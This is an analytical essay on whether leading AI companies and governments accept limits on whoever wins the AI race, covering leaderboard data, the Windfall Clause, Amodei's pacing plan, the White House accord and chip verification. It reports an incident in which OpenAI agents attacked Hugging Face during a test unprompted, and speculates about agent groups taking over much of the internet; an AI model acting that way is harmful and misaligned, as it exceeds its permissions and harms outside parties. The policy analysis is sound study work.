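Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. As of June 2026, the top position had changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

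This makes the race look more open than it may be. The seven weeks measure how long a model stays on top, so a company that replaces its own best model ends that model's time there without losing the lead. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 Pro exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. The top scores are also too close to rank with confidence. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while Epoch's margin of error for each ran from about 158 to about 170.

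The lead in released models can change even when one company's research stays ahead. Suppose company A's research is always one month ahead of company B's. Each releases a model every four months, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. In month 4, A releases a model with five months' worth of progress. In month 6, B releases one with six months' worth, and in month 8, A releases one with nine. The lead changes every two months, and B holds it half the time although its research is always behind.

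The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate and that other companies will struggle to catch them. Even if he is right and each has, say, a 40% chance of winning, each is still more likely to lose than win, so both should want limits on the winner.

### The gap between the United States and China

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

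Computing power seems to explain part of the gap. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as many operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as DeepSeek used for its V4-Pro in April 2026. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and one model's training run is weak evidence of how many chips a country has. The American government evidently thinks chips matter, because it restricts their sale to China, though it has licensed some sales. In November 2026 it also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

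Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer with enough chips and staff can therefore start only a few months behind the best closed models.

None of these lags is a probability of winning. The odds depend heavily on when the race ends, which nobody knows. Suppose the gap between the two countries is seven months today and drifts at random, with a standard deviation of four months after one year and eight months after four. China would then have about a 4% chance of being ahead in a year and about a 19% chance of being ahead in four. (The size of the drift is invented, and policy could easily push the gap one way.)

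Two American officials could therefore agree about the present gap but disagree about whether their country needs insurance. In the logarithmic example, a contender accepts an even split of the prize until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. An official who expects the race to end next year would refuse that split, while one who expects it to last four years would accept.

### If AI research speeds itself up

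The lead in AI has changed hands often, which is some evidence that it will be hard to predict who is ahead when AI systems start to do most of the research, but very little evidence about how long that company would stay ahead. So far people have done most of the research, and companies with similar staff and chips have moved at similar speeds. Once AI systems do most of it, whoever is ahead may pull away and never be overtaken, if slow experiments or scarce chips don't hold the systems back.

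That company might simply have enough chips to run twice as many copies of a system no better than its rival's, so it need not have the best model on sale.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. He is well placed to know what happens inside his own company, but outsiders can't easily check this claim, and he was using it to argue for a policy.

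The insurance motive depends on how suddenly the uncertainty might end. An electoral favourite usually emerges over months of polling, but the leading AI companies are so close that all of them could have good reason to sign limits one month, and one of them might have none a few months later.

### What leaders say about their chances

AI leaders often discuss who should win the race but seldom how likely they are to lose it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building artificial general intelligence before authoritarian states do, as *Against racing to AGI* documents. The paper also quotes the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

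President Trump has said he is proud that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both views fit the theory reasonably well, because a country that feels safe in its lead is freer to talk but has little reason to accept binding limits.

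Amodei is more guarded about his own company. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic can influence others more when it leads, and that it has at times given up large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a long critique of the piece, reports that Amodei also thinks the American advantage over China is big enough to leave room for reasonable precautions.

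None of these leaders describes limits as protection in case he loses the race. That is weak evidence that they don't fear losing, because a chief executive who told investors that his company would probably lose might have trouble raising the money to compete. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing and that Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion. Private memoranda would be better evidence of what these leaders fear, as they were for the atomic bomb, but historians may have to wait decades for them.

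### Stopping for a rival and pausing with a lead

OpenAI made the best-known early promise about the race in its 2018 Charter. It said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was concerned that a race late in development might leave no time for safety precautions.

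OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival would limit OpenAI only if it were losing the race, so it does not provide insurance, which would have to limit the winner. The promise could still make the race safer, because a leader with nobody close behind can be more cautious. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the promise, and it was still competing in 2026, when Anthropic's best model had matched OpenAI's on Epoch's index.

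OpenAI also promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Among the commitments examined here, this comes closest to limiting what a leading company would do after winning. However, the Charter appointed no outsider to decide what counts as undue, and a company can rewrite its own charter.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as its models become more capable. Earlier versions also pledged to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

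A company that is behind would therefore keep going under Anthropic's approach and stop under OpenAI's. Anthropic's rule makes sense if its main fear is that a less careful company will overtake it while it waits. But the rule would seldom apply when the best models are a fraction of a point apart. The policy also covers only how Anthropic develops its systems, so it would not limit a company that had already won safely.

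### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed limiting winnings through a Windfall Clause, in which a company promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Such profits seem unlikely when the company signs, so it gives up little in expectation. This argument weakens as the profits become more likely, which is a reason to ask companies to sign early. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

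The windfall clause was originally meant to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make the race safer. They added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which defines the leader's safety level as its chance of avoiding disaster and sets it equal to the leader's lead divided by enmity.

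Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let *d* measure how much a company dislikes the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level becomes

lead ÷ (enmity × *f*), where *f* = (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t* × *d*),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2 and *d* is 0.4. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the winner must donate half the prize, *f* is 0.625 and safety rises to 0.64. Winning and losing are now closer together in value, so the laggard cuts fewer corners and the leader can be more careful.

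Unlike ordinary insurance, the clause doesn't pay the loser. The loser gains because the race is less likely to end in disaster, and because the loser may prefer that the winner's money go to a good cause rather than stay with the winner.

Once companies know their positions, the leader prefers the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe. The next table gives the formulas' results at full enmity, with *d* at 0.5. A safe win without any donation is worth 1.

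| Lead | Share the leader would pledge | Its payoff with the clause | Its payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A leader that is barely ahead would give away almost everything, because otherwise its win would probably end in disaster. A leader with a lead of 1 can already be completely safe, so any pledge would only cost it money. Both the pledge and the gain from it shrink as the lead grows, much as the surplus did in Moorhouse's model. Here, though, the companies fear an accident, and none of them needs to be risk averse.

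Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign early, before anyone knows who is ahead, will rarely want to leave later, but their own formulas make this doubtful. In their standard example, enmity is 0.5 and there are two companies, each with a random capability between 0 and 2. If *d* is 0.4, each company expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause and 0.60 if the winner must donate everything, so both sign. Once their capabilities become public, the leader compares 0.60 with its payoff without the clause, which equals its safety level. It would prefer no clause if its lead is above 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time.

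The disagreement arises because Bova and colleagues mostly ask whether a leader would accept some clause, which could be far weaker than the one it signed. They acknowledge that a leader would want to weaken a strong pledge. The early clause would hold up much better in a more dangerous race. At full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 1, only 16% of possible leaders would prefer no clause.

To help get everyone to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up anything alone. That wouldn't bind a company founded later. A winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit over the money, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. And because the clause limits only profits, a winner could pay in full and still dominate its rivals.

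### Pacing the frontier

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly. He cited the speed of recent progress and an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

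His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked progress can go, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

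The only commitment concerned the evaluators, and Anthropic made it alone. Employees of leading AI companies had addressed the same theme in an open letter in July, but they can't bind their employers.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It also reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That could make an insurance bargain harder. If companies keep improving their systems but release less, their rivals will know even less about who is ahead.

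Evaluators might partly correct this, since with an employee's access they would probably notice a breakthrough. But Amodei wants them to verify safety practices and report incidents. He doesn't ask them to tell one company how its rivals are doing, and the companies would presumably object to that.

The plan would also keep the contenders in the same order. Amodei says AI developers can coordinate their pace without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A leader can easily accept such terms because it stays in front while everyone slows down, but those behind it get a safer race without any protection from the winner.

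Alberto quotes Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. This comes close to stating a fear of losing, but as a reason to reject a deal. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei asked for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-directed AI improvement, and wider rules on pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. A law would bind companies more firmly than their own promises because a company that won the race could not repeal it. States could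 also impose stricter rules, and following the law would not excuse a company from paying for harm it caused.

The speed limit is the most interesting of the five for the insurance theory because, if it worked, it would stop a small lead from quickly becoming permanent. Rivals would keep competing and keep needing each other's restraint. Amodei supports it because he fears losing control of AI systems, but it might also protect companies that fall behind. It would not constrain a government that exempted its own project.

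Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices, but he argues that to stay influential it must also race towards superintelligence, which pushes the others to speed up. He also considers the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for badly inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a company at the front has more influence over others but also speeds up the field.

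### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

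*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks it and, to a large extent, how. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

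The scope of the audits matters more here than who appoints the auditors. They would check whether each company's controls work as intended, so that, for instance, its models do not break into computer systems by accident. But a company could use a perfectly controlled system to ruin its competitors or take over a ministry, and nothing in the four layers would clearly forbid it. The accord treats the danger as an AI system that disobeys its owner, whereas the insurance motive concerns what owners might do with systems that obey them.

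The signatories said they wanted to build trust with customers and the public, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the audits should give people more confidence in the technology. That motive is closer to pre-commitment than to insurance. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, suggests that another purpose was to avoid heavier regulation. Companies that only wanted to avoid a law would also prefer promises they can drop.

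### Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither limits what either country may build or do.

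A channel could still prevent a war. In a commentary quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government has a clear way to convince the other that it was not attacking. Fear of a mistaken attack gives even a leader confident of winning the race a motive to use the channel. The channel's usefulness depends on details the two governments had not published, such as what counts as an incident and who would take the call.

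The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The dispute over advanced chips remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which expected the presidents to meet again in December.

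Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released afterwards included this, which makes it hard to hold either government to it. If both countries kept to it, it would be a real limit on the use of AI, for the winner of the race as well as the loser. But it would limit very little of what the loser has to fear, because a human general could still order a conquest.

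### Why so few limits on the winner

The table lists the commitments. Commitments on pace or safety apply while contenders are building AI, and limits on its use or on the winner's gains would still matter after one of them had won.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | What it limits | How it can end | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Its pace when a rival is close; loosely, its use of power | OpenAI rewrites it | A race leaves too little time for safety |
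| Windfall Clause, 2020 | Nobody so far | Winnings | As the contract allows | Sharing the benefits |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | Safety, and pace if it is well ahead | Anthropic rewrites it | Danger, weighed against competition |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety | Either company withdraws | Loss of control and cyberattacks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety | A company stops complying | Safety and public trust |
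| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Nothing | Either stops taking part | Shared risks |
| Human control of military AI, November 2026 | Both governments, informally | Use | Either ignores it | Keeping people in charge |

No signatory has publicly given the insurance motive as a reason for these commitments, and nobody has signed one that would seriously restrain a winner. This counts against the theory for companies, since their race looks open enough for all of them to want protection. It is less surprising for the United States, which has been ahead throughout.

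The simplest explanation is that the contenders are worried about accidents, misuse or loss of control, which could hurt the winner too. Almost every reason in the table concerns one of these. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was more worried about the machines than about their owners. Shared danger explains very well what the contenders have signed, but not the lack of limits on the winner, because a company that also feared a rival's victory could ask for those too.

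Perhaps the companies don't expect losing to be that bad. A company that loses in a normal market can shrink, merge or find another product. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that states have much less to fear from losing if the winner gains no decisive strategic advantage. But at least one company leader, Amodei, takes the worst case seriously. According to The Decoder, his June 2026 essay described the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny.

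Companies may also see no need for a private pact because they assume their government would restrain a corporate winner. That assumption is probably reasonable for the milder forms of winning, but it fails if the government becomes the danger or if the winning company is too strong for the government to control.

Competition law better explains why AI companies haven't agreed to slow down together than why they haven't accepted limits on power. It may well prevent an agreement to slow down, a difficulty Amodei mentions. But a company would hardly restrict trade by promising to let outsiders inspect how it uses its most powerful system, or by promising not to help anyone seize a government.

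Overconfidence, which can remove the room for a deal, may also play a part, though no one has measured how likely each contender thinks it is to win. A related explanation is that leaders believe their own side deserves to win. A leader who thinks a democratic victory would be good for the world and an authoritarian one terrible will want to restrain the other side rather than both equally, though he may still cooperate on accidents. Amodei's combination of chip controls and safety talks fits this explanation, as does the American government's. It fits American behaviour better than the other explanations do, because it accounts for both the limits Washington wants and those it avoids.

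The remaining explanation fits the insurance theory better: contenders might want protection but see nobody who could provide it. Evaluators can check a company's safety practices today, but not how it will behave after it has won, and by then they may be unable to do anything about its behavior. If contenders think any promise by the winner would be worthless, they will not give up even a little to get one, however much they fear losing.

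Contenders may also be putting off the question of limits on the winner. Unlike the drafters of a constitution, they have no election date as a deadline, and urgent problems such as the attack on Hugging Face keep taking their attention. If delay is the main reason they haven't agreed on limits, they could still do so later. One sign would be a proposal to make the White House accord law and extend it to how companies and the government may use their most capable systems.

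## Keeping the winner bound

The constitutional drafters Ginsburg describes want their bargain to last but might try to escape it after winning, and a constitution makes escape difficult. A government that wants to get rid of a court usually needs votes it doesn't have, officials who will carry out its orders, and voters who will forgive it. Hungary and Mexico show how quickly a government with a large majority can get past the need for votes.

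A contender with a decisive strategic advantage might face none of the usual obstacles to breaking an agreement. Those obstacles work because the winner needs something from people who can refuse it, and AI systems could replace reluctant officials and soldiers. Forethought points out that the usual penalties for breaking treaties, such as sanctions and a damaged reputation, would not deter a power that could dominate its rivals by breaking one. An agreement therefore has to prevent any signatory from gaining such an advantage, or keep the means of enforcement out of the winner's reach.

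### How reliable a deal has to be

In the logarithmic example, an even split gives each side 5,000 units, worth about 3.7, while racing is worth 4*p* to a side with probability *p* of winning. Suppose the deal holds with probability *q*. If it fails, the side that complied ends up with 1 unit, worth nothing, because it stopped competing while its rival carried on in secret. The deal then beats racing when

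*q* × 3.7 > 4*p*, or roughly *q* > 1.08 × *p*.

The first column of results in the table applies this formula. The other columns assume milder failures, in which the complying side finds out in time to resume racing.

| Chance of winning | Reliability needed if failure leaves 1 unit | If the race restarts with its odds 20 points lower | If the race restarts at the old odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 32% | Any |
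| 80% | 87% | 62% | Any |
| 90% | 97% | 89% | Any |

Offering the leader a larger share does little to make up for the risk that the deal fails. A side with an 80% chance of winning that received 8,000 units instead of 5,000 would still need the deal to have an 82% chance of holding. Even if it received the whole prize, it would need 80%. When a failed deal is as bad as losing the race, a contender with any attitude to risk will reject all terms if it is more likely to win than the deal is to hold.

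The laggard is much easier to satisfy. With a 20% chance of winning, it would accept an even split that had only a 22% chance of lasting. Less risk-averse contenders need more assurance. Under square-root utility, a side with even odds of winning would need the split to have a 71% chance of lasting.

Early warning is valuable because, as the last column shows, the complying side loses nothing from a failed deal if inspectors catch the violation before it changes the odds. Even a fragile agreement is then worth trying. The leader's case probably lies in the middle of the table, since a rival that cheated from far behind would be unlikely to reduce the leader to 1 unit.

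A failed deal also does less damage if nobody has to stop racing to join it. Under the modest guarantee described earlier, the winner keeps 9,500 units and gives the loser 500. A side with even odds of winning should sign if it sees just a 1% chance that the winner would pay, while a side with a 90% chance of winning would need to see about a 7% chance. But the payment comes due when the winner is strongest, so the real chance that it pays could also be very low.

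### Growing in step

Forethought first suggests turning the agreement into a repeated game. Two powers would grow in proportion to each other, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations. This recreates the conditions under which political parties that alternate in power respect a court, but it works only if each side can see the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future.

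Nuclear arms control offers a partial model. The SALT and START treaties relied on satellites and inspections to check the number of weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. AI powers might similarly agree to keep their data centres open to attack. That would be an odd request to make of a government, and it would leave the data centres exposed to other attackers too.

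Fear of losing makes this arrangement more stable than it may sound. Under logarithmic utility, a side that already has half the prize gains by breaking the deal only if it is more than 92% sure that it would then win. A leader would refuse an even split at the same threshold. Monitoring has to stop anyone from secretly becoming that sure of winning, but it can miss some violations.

Binding institutions are most vulnerable to a breakthrough that is easy to hide. A government can count a rival's missiles, but a new training method might fit on a laptop and still double the speed of the rival's research. Forethought acknowledges that the technologies needed to break away could be fairly easy to build up in secret.

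Renegotiating in stages would limit how much each side has to trust the other at any one time, but it would also encourage both to race for a stronger position before the current stage expires. They could reduce this temptation by settling the terms of each new stage several years before the old one ends, although a side that was pulling ahead would have good reason to delay the talks.

### Machines that hold their owner to the terms

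A state could also give AI systems the power to punish violations of an agreement, including its own. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI version could match the penalty to the violation. A state could also install systems that would damage its own economy or armed forces if it broke the agreement.

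The threat wouldn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a state would certainly win if it broke an even split, going from 5,000 units to 10,000, but a device might then destroy all but 1 of those units. Under logarithmic utility, about an 8% chance that the device works is enough to deter the state. Without risk aversion, the device would need a 50% chance.

The harder problem is convincing the other side that the device is real and still connected. Its owner could disable it or build a second set of AI systems that nobody has inspected. A device that went off by mistake would also harm a state that had kept its word.

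A gentler version would train AI systems to refuse orders that break an agreement. If such systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, their refusals would restore one of the obstacles that a decisive winner otherwise escapes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such training is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. They think it may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, for the same reasons that it is hard to make an AI reliably follow anyone's intentions. Inspectors would also have to check that the owner had not retrained the systems since the last visit.

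Forethought's most ambitious idea is a third force that both powers build together, such as an impartial army under AI control, strong enough to defeat whichever one broke the deal. Governments have never managed to create a world police of this kind, partly because whoever took control of it would rule everyone. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI would be harder to corrupt and easier to check than a human general.

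That hope depends on progress nobody has yet made. The enforcer would have a decisive strategic advantage, so a hidden flaw in its training could leave both powers defenceless. It would also have to stay ahead of both as their technology improved, so someone would have to keep upgrading it, and controlling the upgrades would be nearly as valuable as controlling the army.

### A laboratory shared by both countries

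Joint development aims to prevent any country from winning. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up some missiles can spend the money on hospitals, whereas one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. But copying an AI model is almost free, so the leading country could let its rival catch up instantly by sharing its best model.

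Neither side would believe a promise to share, because the other might secretly keep a better model for itself. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments would fund until it was the best in the world. It would produce a single base model, which each country would adapt to its own politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, since a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

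The plan removes the reason to race only while the joint laboratory stays ahead. A government that secretly built a better laboratory could use everything its researchers had learned from the other side. The equal split of computing power is also vulnerable, because the machines must be located in some country, whose government could seize them. The plan makes cheating less attractive, but the two countries would still need inspectors to look for hidden projects.

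American policy has been moving in a different direction. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). China responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groups.

### What inspectors could check

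Nearly all these mechanisms depend on each side knowing what the other is doing with its computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspectors visiting data centres | Needs the host's consent, and visits are not continuous |
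| Usable now | Measuring a site's electricity use | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Works with a cooperative operator | Software that recognises AI training, with 95% accuracy in tests | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Needs engineering | Locating a chip by how fast it answers signals from known servers | A determined state might fake the location |
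| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, or switch themselves off | No working prototype |
| Speculative | Training that starts only with several governments' cryptographic approval | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

The bottom entry comes closest to a binding institution, because it would prevent a leader from starting a large training run without its rival's consent. It is also the furthest from existing. Throughout the review, Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature.

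Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic because inspectors who have access can often do without new technology. They could, for example, count chips and install cameras. Engineers have also begun to work on the missing tools, as Perrigo reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026). But a government that let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres would put its secrets at great risk, and the leader has the most secrets to lose.

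Inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI treaties and found that most of the proposed measures concern known facilities. They expect efforts to find hidden facilities to fail first, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a violator needs. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller sites are harder to tell from other buildings.

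Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch linked 15.7 million of them to a company, but the large facilities it had located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has identified, but their number is still worrying. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by researchers who propose a global pause, estimates that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. A state that had quietly gathered a large part of the untraced chips might have enough.

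New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, because only a handful of companies can make them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. Every year without an agreement adds to the number of untracked chips.

### Chips with built-in rules

Engineers have proposed putting some of the enforcement inside the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This processor can prove what the chip has been doing without revealing confidential information, and can also block forbidden uses. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

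Rivals would have to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest several ways to build that trust. Engineers from both sides could design the device together and justify every choice, which would make it hard to hide a weakness. Each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Each side could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would have good reason to make them strong.

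Inspectors would then compare a random sample of finished chips with the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch that included 1,000 compromised chips. By the same formula, the chance would be 99% if there were 5,000 compromised chips, but only about 10% if there were 100.

Sampling works fairly well against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because that takes a great many chips. It works much less well against theft, because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, someone might need to compromise only one device to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system.

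Ansari doubts that any chip could keep out a government with a specialised laboratory, and argues for the lower standard that an attack should at least leave evidence inspectors can find later. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. But evidence helps only if somebody can still act on it. A broken seal is a useful warning if the state that broke it needs another two years to pull ahead, but its rivals gain nothing from knowing how it cheated once it has a decisive advantage.

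It also matters who can switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an international council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owner was using them. If no method of checking was good enough, the owner would have to power the hardware down and let inspectors confirm that it stayed off. This puts the burden on the owner, who can't gain an advantage by being hard to inspect.

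Today the United States and its allies dominate the design and manufacture of the best chips, so a badly designed remote switch could give one contender power over all the others. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote switches for this reason. Requiring several governments to approve each use would help, but each added approval would make it easier for a violator's friends to block that use.

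### Building the enforcer in time

An enforcer has to be working before the winner is known, because afterwards the winner can refuse to install it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed enclosure in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

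Waiting for better enforcement may still make sense. Suppose two evenly matched powers can sign an even split today that has a 60% chance of holding, or wait for an enforcer that would raise that chance to 95%. If a failed deal leaves the side that complied with 1 unit, signing today is worth about 2.2 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2 for racing. The later deal would be worth 3.5, but the leader would refuse to sign if its chance of winning had risen above 88% by then.

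Waiting is better if there is more than about a 14% chance that the race will still be close enough when the enforcer is ready. If today's deal had an 80% chance of holding, the threshold would be 63%. Contenders with no credible way to enforce a deal therefore have good reason to develop one first, even though they may run out of time. Those with a fairly good method should sign now. Contenders could also start with inspections that leave both sides able to resume racing quickly, then add stronger controls as they become available.

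Delay also weakens the tools. Hardware controls depend on a few companies making all the best chips, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way. These models are small by the leading companies' standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with theirs.

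Diplomacy is moving more slowly than the technology. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November 2026 that the emergency channel for AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials had discussed in September, was still not working. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published a week after that report, examines what the two countries could verify about each other's AI and the limits of such cooperation. Research like this can help prepare for an agreement, but governments would have to pay for the verification hardware and let inspectors in.

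### One superintelligence, or none yet

In the comments on the post by Forethought and finm, OscarD proposes a jointly designed superintelligence, partly as a way to avoid these problems. The system would manage resources in space on behalf of the United States and China, and something like a moral parliament would represent their views. In a more ambitious version, the two countries would agree only on some basic moral principles or a process of reflection, train the system on Western and Chinese texts, and let it decide.

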